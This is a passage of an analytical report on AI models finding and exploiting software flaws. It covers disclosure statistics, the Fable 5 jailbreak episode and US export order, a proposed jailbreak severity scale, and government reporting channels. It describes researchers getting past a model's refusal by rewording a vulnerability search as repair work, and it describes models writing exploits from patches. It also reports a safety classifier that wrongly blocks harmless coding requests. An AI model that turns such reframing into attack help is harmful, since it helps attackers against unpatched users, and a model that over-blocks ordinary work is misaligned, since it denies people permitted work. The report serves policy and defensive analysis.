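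| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reported) | 629 (12.4% of reported) |

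The 94.2 per cent applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed, about one in six. Anthropic sends them the findings that look most serious first. Help Net Security reports that the software company Echo, which analysed the May figures, warned that such a sample may show only how good the best candidates are. Multiplying 37,966 by 0.942 would therefore be a mistake. The percentage also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported, and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

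The 12.4 per cent has a different denominator. Almost two-thirds of the reported findings went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms, which don't need a patch. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the reports were recent. The share of real, reported flaws with a patch is therefore probably higher than 12.4 per cent, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

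The share of reported findings that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, total reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 per cent. These comparisons are approximate because the November page counts findings from several Claude models and Anthropic had removed duplicates from some of the totals.

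Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its candidate vulnerabilities to maintainers if it continued at its early pace. He acknowledged that many candidates would not pass review. By November the pace had fallen slightly and the list of candidates was much longer, so the same crude calculation gives more than four years.

### Why public flaws lag behind the model

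Anyone who judged Mythos Preview only by the flaws with published details would have underestimated it throughout 2026. Before a flaw is made public, someone has to confirm it, report it, wait for a patch and give users time to install it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do. By the time the flaws from April are public, developers may have trained better models.

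It makes sense to publish success rates and costs early, because they don't have to wait until the vulnerabilities are patched. In April, they were almost the only evidence governments and software companies had that they should prepare, though the readers who most needed the warning were also the least able to check it.

A patch can reveal a flaw before anyone publishes an explanation. An attacker compares the old program with the new one to see what changed. If the new version rejects messages over a certain length, the old version probably mishandled long messages. The attacker then tries to crash the old version with a long message and use the crash to take control of the machine. Security researchers use the term "N-day" for a publicly known flaw that many users have not yet patched.

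Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could turn security patches into exploits. They gave the models the source-code changes from 18 Firefox security patches, without the maintainers' tests for the flaws or internet access. Mythos Preview worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla had posted the fix for that flaw in its public code 18 days before releasing it in Firefox, so an attacker with the model could have had more than two weeks to use the exploit.

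Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, but this gave only partial protection. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of 21 patched flaws in the Windows kernel, and each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The attempts cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per successful exploit. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically needs seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of an organisation's enrolled devices. An attacker would still have to reach the victims' machines and avoid detection. The Firefox test also used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Even so, the results support Silvanovich's reason for ending Project Zero's extra 30 days.

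### When repair is the bottleneck

Finding more flaws does not by itself make software safer if maintainers can repair only a few a day. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only completed patches, it leaves out the flaws still waiting and understates how long repairs take.

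The order of repairs then matters more than the number of findings, and setting that order depends on accurate severity ratings. Anthropic reports that Claude's rating exactly matched the outside firm's for 88 per cent of 1,868 findings, close to the 89 per cent it reported for a smaller sample in April. Agreement was lower for the findings Claude rated critical, the most urgent category. The firms kept that rating for 170 of 302, or 56 per cent. They rated most of the others high, so the flaws were usually still serious.

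Help Net Security reports that Echo checked 27 published flaws, eight of which Mythos Preview had rated critical. Only one of the eight kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' own review. To exploit one flaw, in a program called Temporal Server, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, and the maintainers rated it low. The model could not easily see such conditions in the source code. A maintainer who worked through the model's reports in order of its ratings would have made some less urgent repairs first.

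Slow reporting is also dangerous. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. Although some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or bugs that nobody would fix, Anthropic says many are real flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Anthropic wants these flaws repaired, unlike the NSA with the flaws behind WannaCry. But a thief who stole the list would have the same advantage, because the software's makers could not start fixing flaws they didn't know about.

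Reporting everything at once would shorten the list but swamp the maintainers. Helping them fix the flaws avoids this trade-off. Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports where it can, and has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers handle bug reports. Companies that search their own code also have fewer steps to go through. They used a separate Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, far more than the open-source maintainers had patched by November.

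Anthropic nevertheless announced on 16 November, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), that it would give maintainers less time before disclosure, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives one of Silvanovich's reasons, that AI makes it more likely someone else will find the same flaw. There is some evidence of this in Anthropic's own ledger, where Garrity found several patches older than Anthropic's reports. In another case, a group called AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

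The new deadlines apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and commits Anthropic to agreeing on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. A short deadline can work if the reports arrive slowly enough. Otherwise, Anthropic will have to grant many exceptions or publish exploitable flaws that nobody has fixed.

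The policy is also still unclear about what Anthropic will publish. Garrity pointed out that in the old version, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. The new version includes both promises, with shorter periods. The promises are compatible if "details" means less than "full technical details", but the policy does not explain the difference.

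### The claims against the later record

Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer tool curl, dismissed the excitement about Mythos Preview as mainly marketing. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*, a Czech news report, says the model found only one security flaw in curl, a minor one. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems at a markedly higher rate than earlier tools. Garrity thought it odd that a company claiming to have found thousands of serious flaws had publicly identified only one by its CVE number.

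Later evidence addresses much of Garrity's complaint. By November, Claude's findings had led to 230 CVE records and 629 known patches. The patches are better evidence than the 6,009 confirmations, because Anthropic hired the firms that confirmed the findings, while maintainers have little reason to patch bugs that aren't real. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

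Public evidence only partly supports the April claim of "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws. In Anthropic's comparison of severity ratings for 1,868 findings, the outside firms rated 189 critical and 1,222 high, a total of 1,411. The claim also covered commercial software, and the comparison omits many confirmed findings, so the true total could well be several thousand, though outsiders cannot yet count the flaws.

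Stenberg's comparison with earlier tools is harder to settle. Mozilla found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version, but those counts don't show how much effort went into each search. Results from curl, a single well-tested program, are also a poor guide to other programs. The research organisation Epoch AI observed a spike in publicly disclosed flaws from 21 major software producers and open-source projects. It considers easier discovery almost certainly part of the reason, but does not attribute the whole increase to it.

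The 90-fold improvement in writing Firefox exploits remains the least certain of the April figures. UK AISI's tests are independent evidence that Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than earlier models, but they did not repeat the Firefox experiment. In the later test by Xiao and colleagues, in which the models started from patches, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight Firefox flaws and Opus 4.6 for one. Mythos Preview was well ahead in both tests, but a rival or regulator would have been badly misled by taking 90 as a general measure of the gap between the two models.

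## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the US export order, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government restricted both models because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Very few outsiders had read the researchers' report, so most people who argued about the jailbreak's severity had not seen the evidence.

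### From the release to the order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. None found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. At launch, Anthropic said it expected people to find narrower ones.

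Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Its account of what happened next comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which also relies on unnamed sources, makes the contact sound more deliberate. It says that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

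The unnamed sources also disagree about Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic said publicly that the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the concern. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

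The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied even inside the United States, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

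Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

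Project Zero gives the vendor seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. If Anthropic's source is right, the government allowed 90 minutes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the government, because Anthropic could switch off a hosted model at once, while a browser maker cannot remove its browser from millions of computers. But switching off Fable 5 also took it away from people who were using it to repair software.

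### What the researchers did

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She described the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which the firm published. Amazon's researchers gathered open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they presented the job as repair work. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

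An attacker could still use such answers. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the repair shows where the flaw is. A script that tests a repair by trying to trigger the flaw may also work against a machine that lacks the repair. Security teams call such a script a "proof of concept". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said they centred on Fable 5's ability to write these scripts.

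Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. That seems wrong in the ordinary sense of "bypass", since Fable 5 refused one wording of a request and accepted another. Her stronger argument was that defenders need to make exactly these requests every day. She predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

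### The two accounts

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version in a public post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware reports that he said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

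Anthropic said that on 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a demonstration it had seen, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could find without any bypass. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

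These accounts may be compatible. A company that considers a finding trivial might well refuse to withdraw its product, and an official who considers it grave might call that a refusal to act. Outsiders could not judge how serious the finding was without the report.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the order ended, said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5.

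This comparison is the best public evidence about the jailbreak, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Anthropic also said what the models could do but not how often they did it. If Fable 5 wrote the demonstration in 9 of 10 attempts and Haiku in 1 of 50, both could do it, but at the same price per attempt, each success with Haiku would cost an attacker 45 times as much. The difference might be a few dollars for one demonstration against a known flaw, but it would matter a great deal in a search through thousands of programs.

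The two sides were also judging different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any weakness in the safeguards of such a capable model is alarming, because someone may find a way to extend it. Anthropic argued that this particular jailbreak led to nothing special. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview support the official's premise about capability, and Anthropic's comparison supports its claim about the technique.

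There may have been other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the government approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises a Semafor report, from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The evidence for this was unclear. The administration and Anthropic had also fallen out earlier over military use of the company's models. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding set off an action that some officials already wanted.

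### The security executives' letter

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, and nearly 150 people had signed by Tuesday. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said attackers would switch to other models, while defenders would lose the best one. The signatories also asked for a democratic process for making AI rules and, according to Defense One (2026), for transparent enforcement that gives companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem.

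The number of signatures is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself. Moussouris, who signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, and she thought she was the only outside expert who had. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. The signatories are more reliable on how security teams work, and they agreed that defenders routinely ask models to do what Amazon's researchers had asked.

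### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

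The figure covers one technique, so it does not show how the classifier would handle the same request disguised differently. A 1 per cent failure rate also does not stop someone who can make hundreds of attempts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days partly to detect and end such persistence.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase to compare with the 99 per cent. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a few of them will be harmful, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". It had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users had complained, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

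Even a small error rate could block many legitimate requests. Suppose that users make a million legitimate coding requests in a day and 1,000 requests that use the technique, and the classifier stops 990 of those 1,000. If it also wrongly stops an extra 0.5 per cent of the legitimate requests, it blocks 5,000 of them, about five for every use of the technique that it stops.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The fix therefore met the demand to close the jailbreak, but it isn't clear that it kept attackers from getting anything in Amazon's report. It may still be useful if a similar request would have led Fable 5 to do something that only it can do.

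Moussouris had warned that any fix would hurt defenders, and Anthropic's admission confirms this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders now get a weaker model for routine work and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thought every US developer was now under pressure to block too much to avoid an export order of its own. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a small example. When its author asked Fable 5 to find recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier sent his request to Opus 4.8.

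According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Their newsletter also describes a proof, published that June by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If some jailbreak is always possible, a government needs a way to decide which jailbreaks justify taking a model offline.

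### How the severity scale works

Anthropic proposed one in early July. Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with feedback from its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
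| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work separates knowing the technique from a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or nearly as easy to find |

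The degree of success affects two of the axes. A jailbreak that needs many retries is harder to weaponise. One that mixes good answers with useless ones gives less capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The only exception is that if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

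Assessors may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick remedy, or if the jailbreak became worse in combination with another. This prevents developers from arguing the level down, but a nervous official could still push for a higher one. The draft leaves open who makes the final judgement.

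Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, an assessor might have given the jailbreak 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability, a total of 7. (These scores are invented.) If someone used the same jailbreak on a present-day model and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The lower level comes from a new calculation and not from discretion, so the floor rule does not forbid it.

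Measuring danger against existing tools makes sense for Log4Shell because defenders have the scanners too. It is less reassuring when the existing tools are other AI models. If several companies release models that can write working exploits, a jailbreak that gets another model to do so may score zero, even though criminals now have more exploits. Each developer could then excuse its own model by citing the others. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse from researchers who publish a dangerous finding because someone else soon will.

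### Secrecy lowers the score

Under the discoverability rule, a jailbreak's severity grade rises when someone publishes it. A technique scores 0 while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public. This is reasonable for a developer deciding how fast to respond, since a secret technique leaves more time for a repair. But the grade also partly measures how the finder behaved, so a developer that persuades finders to stay silent can truthfully report lower grades even if it repairs nothing.

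The rule is also ambiguous about jailbreaks like Amazon's. Under the draft, a technique scores full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. On 10 June Amazon's technique arguably fitted both descriptions, because it was a simple change of wording known only to a few people. Scoring it 0 would have meant assuming that nobody else would think of it, but the cases that persuaded Project Zero to shorten its deadlines suggest that several people often find the same weakness at about the same time. Once newspapers had described the technique, it would clearly have scored full marks.

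A published grade would still reveal less than the figures behind it. An attacker who reads that a model has an open CJS-3 jailbreak learns that the jailbreak is worth looking for, but not how many attempts it takes or which tasks it works on. Customers and officials would learn roughly how worried to be, but they would have to trust whoever did the scoring, as they would with the threshold results that Bowen and colleagues recommend.

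### Could a score have changed the response?

If the scale had existed on 11 June, anyone scoring the jailbreak on its first axis would have had to ask whether other models could do the same. Amazon's researchers had already tried their prompts on an Opus model, so their report may have contained part of the answer. If Anthropic's later comparison is right, the capability gain was zero. Jassy could then have told Bessent that his team had found a CJS-0 jailbreak, which Bessent would have been very unlikely to treat as an emergency.

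But the number would have settled little unless officials trusted whoever produced it. Anthropic told them on 12 June that other models could do the same, and they did not accept it. A CJS-0 rating from Anthropic would only have repeated that claim. CAISI could have run the comparison instead. Checking a handful of known flaws against a few public models need not take long, but it would probably have taken more than 90 minutes. Officials who already wanted export controls, or who believed that a Chinese-linked group was using the jailbreak, could also have raised the level at their discretion.

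The US government's experience with software flaws is a warning against relying on severity alone. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's proposal, rates flaws from 0 to 10. The Resilient Cyber article explains that the government used CVSS ratings for years to set repair deadlines, then replaced them with a method that also considers whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The four CJS axes don't measure whether anyone is using the jailbreak, or distinguish a customer-service chatbot from a model that can operate a company's servers. The article also argues that companies should not own the scale that grades their products, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit. The objection is sound, although the author helped to found OWASP's competing scale.

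Both sides apparently saw some use in a common measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is. On 18 June Politico reported that a deal to restore the models would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. I suspect a trusted score would have made the government's response milder but not prevented it. The government might have demanded a fix within days while leaving Fable 5 available, which is roughly what the open letter's signatories wanted.

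### Who will report the next one

Amazon reported its finding to Anthropic, which could fix the problem, as a software researcher would. It then told the US government, which had the power to ban Fable 5, and within about a day the product was no longer available. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected that. One Amazon engineer told them that some colleagues joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never being able to use Fable 5.

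A researcher who relies on a model for defensive work now has a reason to keep quiet about its minor jailbreaks, or at least tell only the developer. Developers have a reason to show such reports to fewer people. Anthropic sought an independent opinion from Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and Axios reports that the administration then portrayed her as a "radical Democrat". A developer might also avoid the problem by making its model worse at security work, the outcome Stamos and the other signatories feared most.

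The order could have the opposite effect on competitors, because a company that can get a rival's model withdrawn by calling an official has a strong reason to look for jailbreaks in it and exaggerate what they do. Axios did not name the other companies that called the administration, so it is unclear whether any of them competed with Anthropic. An agreed scale would help, because an official could ask the caller how large the capability gain was and have CAISI check the answer.

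Anthropic responded by opening a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, promising to notify the government quickly of significant ones, and agreeing to take part in the new federal clearing house for vulnerabilities. These commitments should make it less likely that officials first hear of a jailbreak from someone other than Anthropic. But they do not oblige the government to wait for a fix before acting, so a researcher who reports a minor jailbreak still cannot be sure of a proportionate response.

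## Reporting capabilities to governments and defenders before the public

The US government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak informally, through conversations between Amazon's chief executive and senior officials. Two years earlier, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had proposed a regular reporting channel in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They interviewed 66 experts and modelled their plan loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Findings about dangerous capabilities would go first to a trusted office, which would pass them to whoever could reduce the danger. The public would hear later, to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare.

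### From finder to defender

A *dual-use capability* can serve both attack and defence. O'Brien and colleagues defined it, using the wording of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

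Findings could come from a developer's own staff, contractors such as METR, government testers or independent researchers. Congress would require the largest developers to report, and anyone else could report voluntarily. Many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague to settle what should be reported. A company unsure of the threshold might report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the office, or report nothing because it doubted the law would protect it. O'Brien and colleagues left the thresholds to a later effort, preferably led by the US standards institute, NIST. They also wanted reporting deadlines, and cited existing rules that give infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour.

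The office, which they call the coordinator, would check what kind of danger a report described and send it to the right agency. It would collect only the information it needed to do this, because a store of such reports would attract spies. They estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. Anthropic alone had sent software maintainers 5,087 reports by November 2026, so an office of this size could cope only if people reported capabilities to it rather than individual bugs.

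A lead agency for each type of risk would then organise the defence with other agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA would lead on cyberattacks. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) suggests the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons, and proposes referring threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths to the president. The coordinator would handle dangers that belong to no existing agency, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers, until someone more suitable took over.

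O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model and limits its use. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, with very little effect.

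If the model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at $400 each, CISA would need the test set-up and transcripts to check this. The National Security Council could use the expected cost, about $571 per success, to judge how many attackers could afford the method, without seeing the commands. An electricity company would need the flaws in its own equipment but not the success rate. The ending is optimistic, though, because it assumes that operators can make the repairs within a year. By November 2026, only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a known patch.

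### No single vendor and no patch

A bug report goes to the program's maker, but someone who finds that a model can discover bugs in thousands of programs has no single maker to tell. Restricting access to the model doesn't fix the programs.

The possible responses therefore go beyond a patch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government could test similar models to see how common the capability is, or require better protection of the weights. Cloud companies could refuse to host a dangerous model, and DNA suppliers could improve their screening. Kraprayoon and colleagues distinguish capability reports from incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong.

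It is also harder to decide when the secrecy should end. According to O'Brien and colleagues, early warning works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A leak, a theft of weights or a rival's next training run could end both conditions, whether or not defenders were ready. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports a joint statement by cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Without citing secret evidence, the agencies said they expected hacking capabilities like those of Fable 5 to be widely available within the year, which would limit defenders' head start to months.

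### The June 2026 order

Biden's order required some developers to report test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn this requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He signed his own order on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), the earlier version was broader and had reportedly met resistance from technology executives.

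Section 2(d) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. It is to discover and validate software flaws, stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches for them, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

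A developer whose model had become better at hacking could give the bug clearinghouse in section 2(d) the flaws the model had found, but that section does not mention reports about the model itself. Section 3 covers models, but only their cyber capabilities. Agencies must develop a classified test, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select.

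The section explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering two models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would have to consider that the government can act without the developer's consent.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A senior official told reporters that government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House would not name the participating companies, and the early-access framework, due in early August, was not yet public. According to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the administration said Gold Eagle was already collecting reports from several industries and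 helping to get patches installed. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not explained which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

In August CISA introduced a Gold Eagle tool that collects vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (ExecutiveGov) says that reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, the agency's existing disclosure platform. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to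 patch first. Such help would be useful to maintainers who receive reports of the same flaw from several people with similar AI tools.

### What developers tell the government and each other

When the export order ended on 30 June, Anthropic made promises to the government that go beyond section 2(d). If a new model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and have its technical staff work alongside the testers. The company will share new safeguards built in response to jailbreaks or misuse so that officials can test them independently, and will send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised computing power for government testing. Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report, so these promises leave the reporting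 threshold unsettled.

Much of the testing so far has involved CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress to fund it. CAISI checked Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. The June order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA and has the Commerce Department take part through NIST, CAISI's parent body, but it does not name CAISI.

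The choice of agency affects whether companies will report. O'Brien and colleagues thought firms might worry less about reporting to the institute because NIST is not a regulator. Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly because it had gained expertise from administering export controls. After June 2026, the bureau's export-control role looks like a disadvantage, because a developer would be sending evidence about its model to the agency responsible for the kind of restriction that took Fable 5 offline.

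Developers also have reasons to warn one another. If one company's model can suddenly plan a network attack, a competitor's model of similar size may be able to do the same, even if no one has tested it. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that companies rarely shared such results because they feared losing trade secrets and were unsure whether competition law allowed it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

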